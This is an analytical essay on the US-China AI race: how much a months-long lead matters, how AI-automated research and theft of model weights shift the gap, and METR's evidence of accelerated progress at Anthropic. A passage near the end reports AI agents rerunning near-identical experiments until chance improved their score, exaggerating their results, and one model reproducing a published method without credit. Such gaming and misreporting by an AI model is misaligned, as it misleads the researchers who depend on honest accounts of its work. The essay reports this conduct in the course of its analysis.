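Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models sooner with less testing, and make governments afraid to regulate them. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. The decision to withhold Mythos is some evidence that a lead helps, because withholding it would have protected nobody if an equally capable open-weight model had existed in April.

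But a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should be left to police itself. Amodei admits that being ahead lets Anthropic set an example but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, and that even its best safety practices are far from adequate. A lead over China also does not ease the pressure from American competitors, who may be only weeks behind.

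A very large lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard warns that Beijing could believe it had limited time to act, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became lasting. This concern applies much more to a lead of several years than to one of a few months.

### Ding's case for decades

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a short lead matters much. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he draws on research into more than ten general-purpose technologies, which affect many parts of an economy, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics and less through dramatic new weapons.

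Ding expects the same of AI because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. Three OpenAI engineers built a software product using only code written by AI. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor code, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising it. Ding thinks that repeating such changes across an army or an economy will take far longer. Chinese companies also tend to adopt new technology slowly. They use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud providers. China would therefore not become as powerful as the United States just by having equally good models.

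If Ding is right, a model's economic and military effects may arrive ten years or more after its release, so a six-month head start will hardly change them. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so even with equal models it could use roughly nine times as many AI workers. On both accounts, a country's power depends more on how widely it uses AI than on who had the best model in a given month.

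Anthropic disagrees, at least about armed forces. It argues that a government with a new ability to target weapons, find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms could use it "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that this claim rests on the fast development of weapons in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated how well AI works in drones.

Anthropic's claim is more convincing for hacking than for drones, because an army needs factories, supplies and training to use a new drone, while a hacking team can start using a new model the day it gets one. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, including Anthropic's, to attack real organisations with ordinary tools. Firefox's developers also changed how much they fixed within weeks. Still, Lohn said in April 2026 that the danger that AI would greatly strengthen Chinese hackers was more hypothetical than real, and that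 it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The cyber problem may be even worse if large organisations take years to change, as they did in Ding's history. Hospitals and power companies would then be slow to install fixes and adopt AI defences, while a small group of attackers could adapt at once.

### What months can and cannot do

Amodei's strongest claim about military power also concerns years. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a country three years behind in AI is compared to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Nothing in that comparison implies that a country six months behind would be helpless. Bauschard suggests judging a lead by whether it changes what one side can do to the other, and by that standard a few months count for some purposes and not for others:

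| Use of the lead | Time it needs | Is a lead of 4 to 8 months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in software that updates itself | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Using a newly found flaw before the target fixes it | Days to months | Yes |
| A 60 to 90 day wait before a new model does AI research | 2 to 3 months | Yes, if nobody steals the weights |
| Protecting systems that are hard to update | Often longer than the buffer | Only in part |
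| Amodei's extra work on alignment | 1 to 2 years | No |
| Lifland's slowdown | Many years | No |
| Military superiority like that of Marines over swordsmen | About 3 years | No |
| Changing an economy or an army | Decades, if Ding is right | No |

Delaying theft by two or three months helps most with models that can do damage quickly, especially through hacking, and it helps only if defenders use the time. It achieves little for an ordinary office assistant, because most of the benefits come from years of gradual adoption. Uses that take years would require a much longer lead, which stopping theft cannot create while rivals catch up through their own research. A short lead could matter far more if it grew by itself, which might happen once AI does most of the research that produces better AI.

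## Whether AI-automated research would end catch-up

The leader's advantage could grow without any new restriction on rivals if its own models sped up its research. A company can use its best model for research before releasing it, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Rivals cannot buy or distill an unreleased model. The lag in months might then stay the same while the difference in ability grew, because the leader would make more progress each month.

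### A leader at three times normal speed

Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader finishes a model that can do research. For the next six months, the leader's research runs at three times its old pace, while the rival's pace stays the same. The leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace, and the rival makes six months' worth. Measured at the old pace, the gap grows from six months to 18.

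Testers would not notice at first, because the published lag looks backward and would still be six months in month six. It would start to grow only after that:

| Month | Leader's level | Rival's level | Gap in ordinary months | Lag that testers would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 12 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 6 months |
| 12 | 36 | 6 | 30 | 10 months |

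The last row assumes that neither side changes its pace, but the rival might speed up. In month six it has a model as good as the one that sped up the leader. If it has the chips and skill to use that model equally well, it can triple its pace and reach the leader's month-six level six months later. It then stays six months behind the leader for as long as both keep automating. If its chips allow only one and a half times the normal pace, covering those 18 months of ordinary progress takes a year.

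Automated research lengthens the lag only if the rival cannot automate as well as the leader did. But even if the lag stays at six months, each of those months brings as much progress as three months did before automation, so a theft that saves the rival some of that time gives it a larger gain.

### If the rival steals the research model

Banerjee assumed that stealing a model that made research five times as fast would give the thief the full fivefold speed-up. That overestimates the gain for a thief with few chips, who could run fewer copies of the model and fewer experiments.

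Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of how research speed depends on labour and chips:

research speed = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If the leader runs enough copies of its model to multiply its research labour by nine, its research goes three times as fast. A thief with only enough chips to multiply its labour by 2.25 does research 1.5 times as fast.

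Suppose the rival steals the model in month one and needs a month to adapt it. The stolen model is at level 3, because the leader has been moving at three times normal speed for a month. From month two the rival improves that model at its own speed. The gap in month six depends on how fast that is:

| What the rival does | Gap in month six, in ordinary months |
|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 18 |
| Steals in month one, then works at 1.5 times normal speed | 9 |
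| Steals in month one, then works at twice normal speed | 7 |
| Steals in month one, then works at three times normal speed | 3 |
| Steals in month four, then works at 1.5 times normal speed | 4.5 |

At 1.5 times normal speed, the early theft cuts the gap by nine months. Seven of those come from having the better model and two from the faster research, although the research adds more the longer it goes on. The table assumes that the rival can keep improving the stolen model as if it had trained it. If the rival can only use the copy to speed up work on its own models, the gap in month six is 16 months.

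In the last row, the later theft leaves a smaller gap in month six than the early one, because the thief gets a much better model. Delay still raises the leader's average lead over the six months, which is about ten ordinary months if the theft comes in month four and about seven if it comes in month one. But one late theft can wipe out most of what a period of fast research has gained, and a thief who expects only one chance has good reason to wait. When research is accelerating, a company therefore has to keep its weights safe until it has used its lead for its intended purpose, such as repairing software or making the next model safer.

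### How much of the research AI already does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers get more than twice as much done overall, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

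Claude is strongest when people have fixed the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

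Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had Claude models suggest a better next step. The judge, another copy of Claude that could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos's suggestion to the researcher's step in 64 per cent of cases. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

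The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined surveys, performance data for released and unreleased models, and figures on training compute and staffing. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

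The figure of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. METR's staff had no obvious wish for this result, and it surprised several of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

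Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has sped up researchers far more than twofold. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold, though Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up from internal models at about twelvefold.

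The growth rates used earlier to estimate China's lag lead to a similar result. If added compute makes frontier training five times as effective each year and better methods make it three times as effective, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve about 3.5 times as fast. That takes about 12 times as much labour.

AI agents still do badly at carrying out a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a post-training technique. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance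 produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated how new and useful the methods were.

Newer models, which had probably read the SDPO paper during training, did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. This suggests that neither leading laboratories nor their rivals can yet give an agent a published paper and expect a faithful copy of the method.

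Other researchers had reached a similar result in July 2026 with two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had done the original research rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model working in a different setup failed in the same ways.

Agents that fail when working alone can still make a team much faster, because people supply the judgement the agents lack. The speed of the whole team matters more to how far rivals lag than whether the model could replace the team. OpenAI's evidence fits this. Its GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt, according to The Decoder. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

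Experts disagree about how much AI will automate and speed up research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's CSET held in July 2025. Some people in the field expected full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use. METR's finding counts against the second view, at least for Anthropic. But according to AISI's *Technical primer*, from late November 2026, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

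### What could slow the leader down

Experiments need chips as well as researchers, and Epoch AI found that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. By the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in research labour with the same chips speeds up research only tenfold. The gains would level off sooner if extra labour were a poorer substitute for experiments than the rule assumes.

Another brake is that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the question as whether the returns to software research are above or below one. Returns of one mean that doubling the total research done so far doubles how efficiently software uses chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means proportionally more research, and the first doubling of efficiency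 takes four months:

| Returns | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 7.2 months | 9.8 months |

Whether AI-automated research would end catch-up depends partly on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is above one, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips stays fixed. If it is below one, progress slows and followers have time to catch up. Nobody knows what this number will be over the next few years.

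Training would also set a minimum time between models, unless companies learned to train in shorter bursts. If a run takes three months, faster researchers can improve it but can't finish it in a week.

People also limit how fast research can go. Engineers at Anthropic now write code faster than their colleagues can review it, and they produce more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times as fast, which is the speed-up in Banerjee's example.

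METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. If the speed-up stalled at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, the gap in the six-month example would grow from six months of ordinary progress to only nine, and a rival would gain much less by stealing the research model.

### Rivals can automate research too

The Chinese companies are also trying to automate their research. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that they hoped to close the gap this way. MiniMax had already said that its M2.7 model did 30 to 50 per cent of the work in some of the company's research, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). VentureBeat reported that MiniMax had used the model to build, monitor and improve the software for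 its own reinforcement learning. MiniMax chose which work to count, so the percentage is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

Z.ai gave a more specific example in September, which 爱范儿 described in *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026). The company wanted to run its GLM-5.3 Flash model on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, which have limited memory and immature software. An agent powered by GLM-5.3 looked for bottlenecks, proposed fixes and wrote some of the code. Within two weeks the system carried all the model's traffic and handled 3.2 times as much work as the first version. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, called this an early form of self-improvement, but still far from true self-improvement.

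Part of the gain probably came from the normal progress of moving a model to unfamiliar hardware, and running a model is a narrower job than inventing better ones. Still, the work eased the chip shortage, which holds Chinese companies back most. A company that gets three times as much out of its chips needs only a third as many for the same work and can use the rest for other things, so automated engineering could help a company short of chips more than one with plenty.

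Chinese developers may already be benefiting from AI-automated research. Suppose they were six months behind Anthropic in October 2025, when METR's period of faster progress at the company began. If Anthropic had then doubled its pace while theirs stayed the same, testers would have measured a lag of about nine months in October 2026. With a speedup of only 1.4 times, the lag would have been nearly eight months. Yet most outside measurements in the second half of 2026 put it near four months.

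Either Chinese companies have sped up as well, through automation, distillation or copying, or the faster progress is mostly in models that the public cannot test. There is some evidence for hidden progress. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be seen as showing one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data includes Anthropic's internal models. A thief who took one of those would gain far more than the four-month lag suggests.

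The simplest limit on rivals is compute. Epoch AI notes that a company with more compute can run more copies of its best AI on research, so the gap in ability could widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that the American advantage rests mainly on compute, which China is determined to match.

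The leader can also restrict what rivals do with a model it sells. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained in June, in a thread that Willison (2026) reposted, that Anthropic used its top model for its own frontier research and had said it would sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard wanted everyone except the leading company to be allowed to use the model for such work. These restrictions would not bind a thief with the weights, or anyone with a good enough open-weight model.

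A six-month-old open-weight research model may be good enough for a rival if research ability does not rise too steeply from one generation to the next. If the leader's newest model triples research speed and the best open model doubles it, a rival using the open model gets half of the extra speed without theft. Stealing the newest model would then matter less than its test scores suggest. But if research ability appears suddenly, so that one generation can run long projects and the previous one cannot, a six-month-old model may give almost no speed-up.

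### When delaying theft would matter more again

Delaying theft would be worth far more if the leader's unreleased model sped up research much more than any model rivals could train, rent or download. The thief would also need enough chips to use the stolen model for research, so China has more to gain than states with very few chips.

Security would also have to last long enough. If research stayed at three times normal speed for a year, protecting the weights for two months would help little, because the thief could take a better model in month three. Defenders would need to protect each new model from the end of training, before anyone outside the company knew it existed. A six-month delay would matter much more than it does today if the company used it for defences or safety work that it could not do later.

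The arrival of these conditions would show in several ways:

- **Rivals would take longer to match a particular model.** Trend lines from the summer of 2026 had Chinese models reaching Mythos's overall score between late December 2026 and March 2027. If they were still well short by the summer of 2027, the leaders would probably be pulling away. This is a better sign than the usual lag, which starts to grow only after the leader has been accelerating for some time.
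- **Companies would hold back their best research models** for longer, or sell weaker versions, while reporting that the internal ones were doing more of the work.
- **AI agents would do whole projects well.** A model that matched most of SDPO's gain in a new version of Owen and Bye's test, with a method it had not read about, would be strong evidence that the models no longer needed human judgement at every step.
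- **Chinese companies would stop keeping pace with automation.** If Z.ai and MiniMax used agents to improve training as well as to run models, and their releases came no later than before, rivals would still be following the leader's path.

One sign of AI-automated research may already have appeared at Anthropic. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it reaches if AI doubles the fastest pace of progress it sustained before AI helped much. In the autumn it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe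 from them was low. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. It is much less certain whether Chinese companies have doubled their own pace, because nobody has examined them in the same way.
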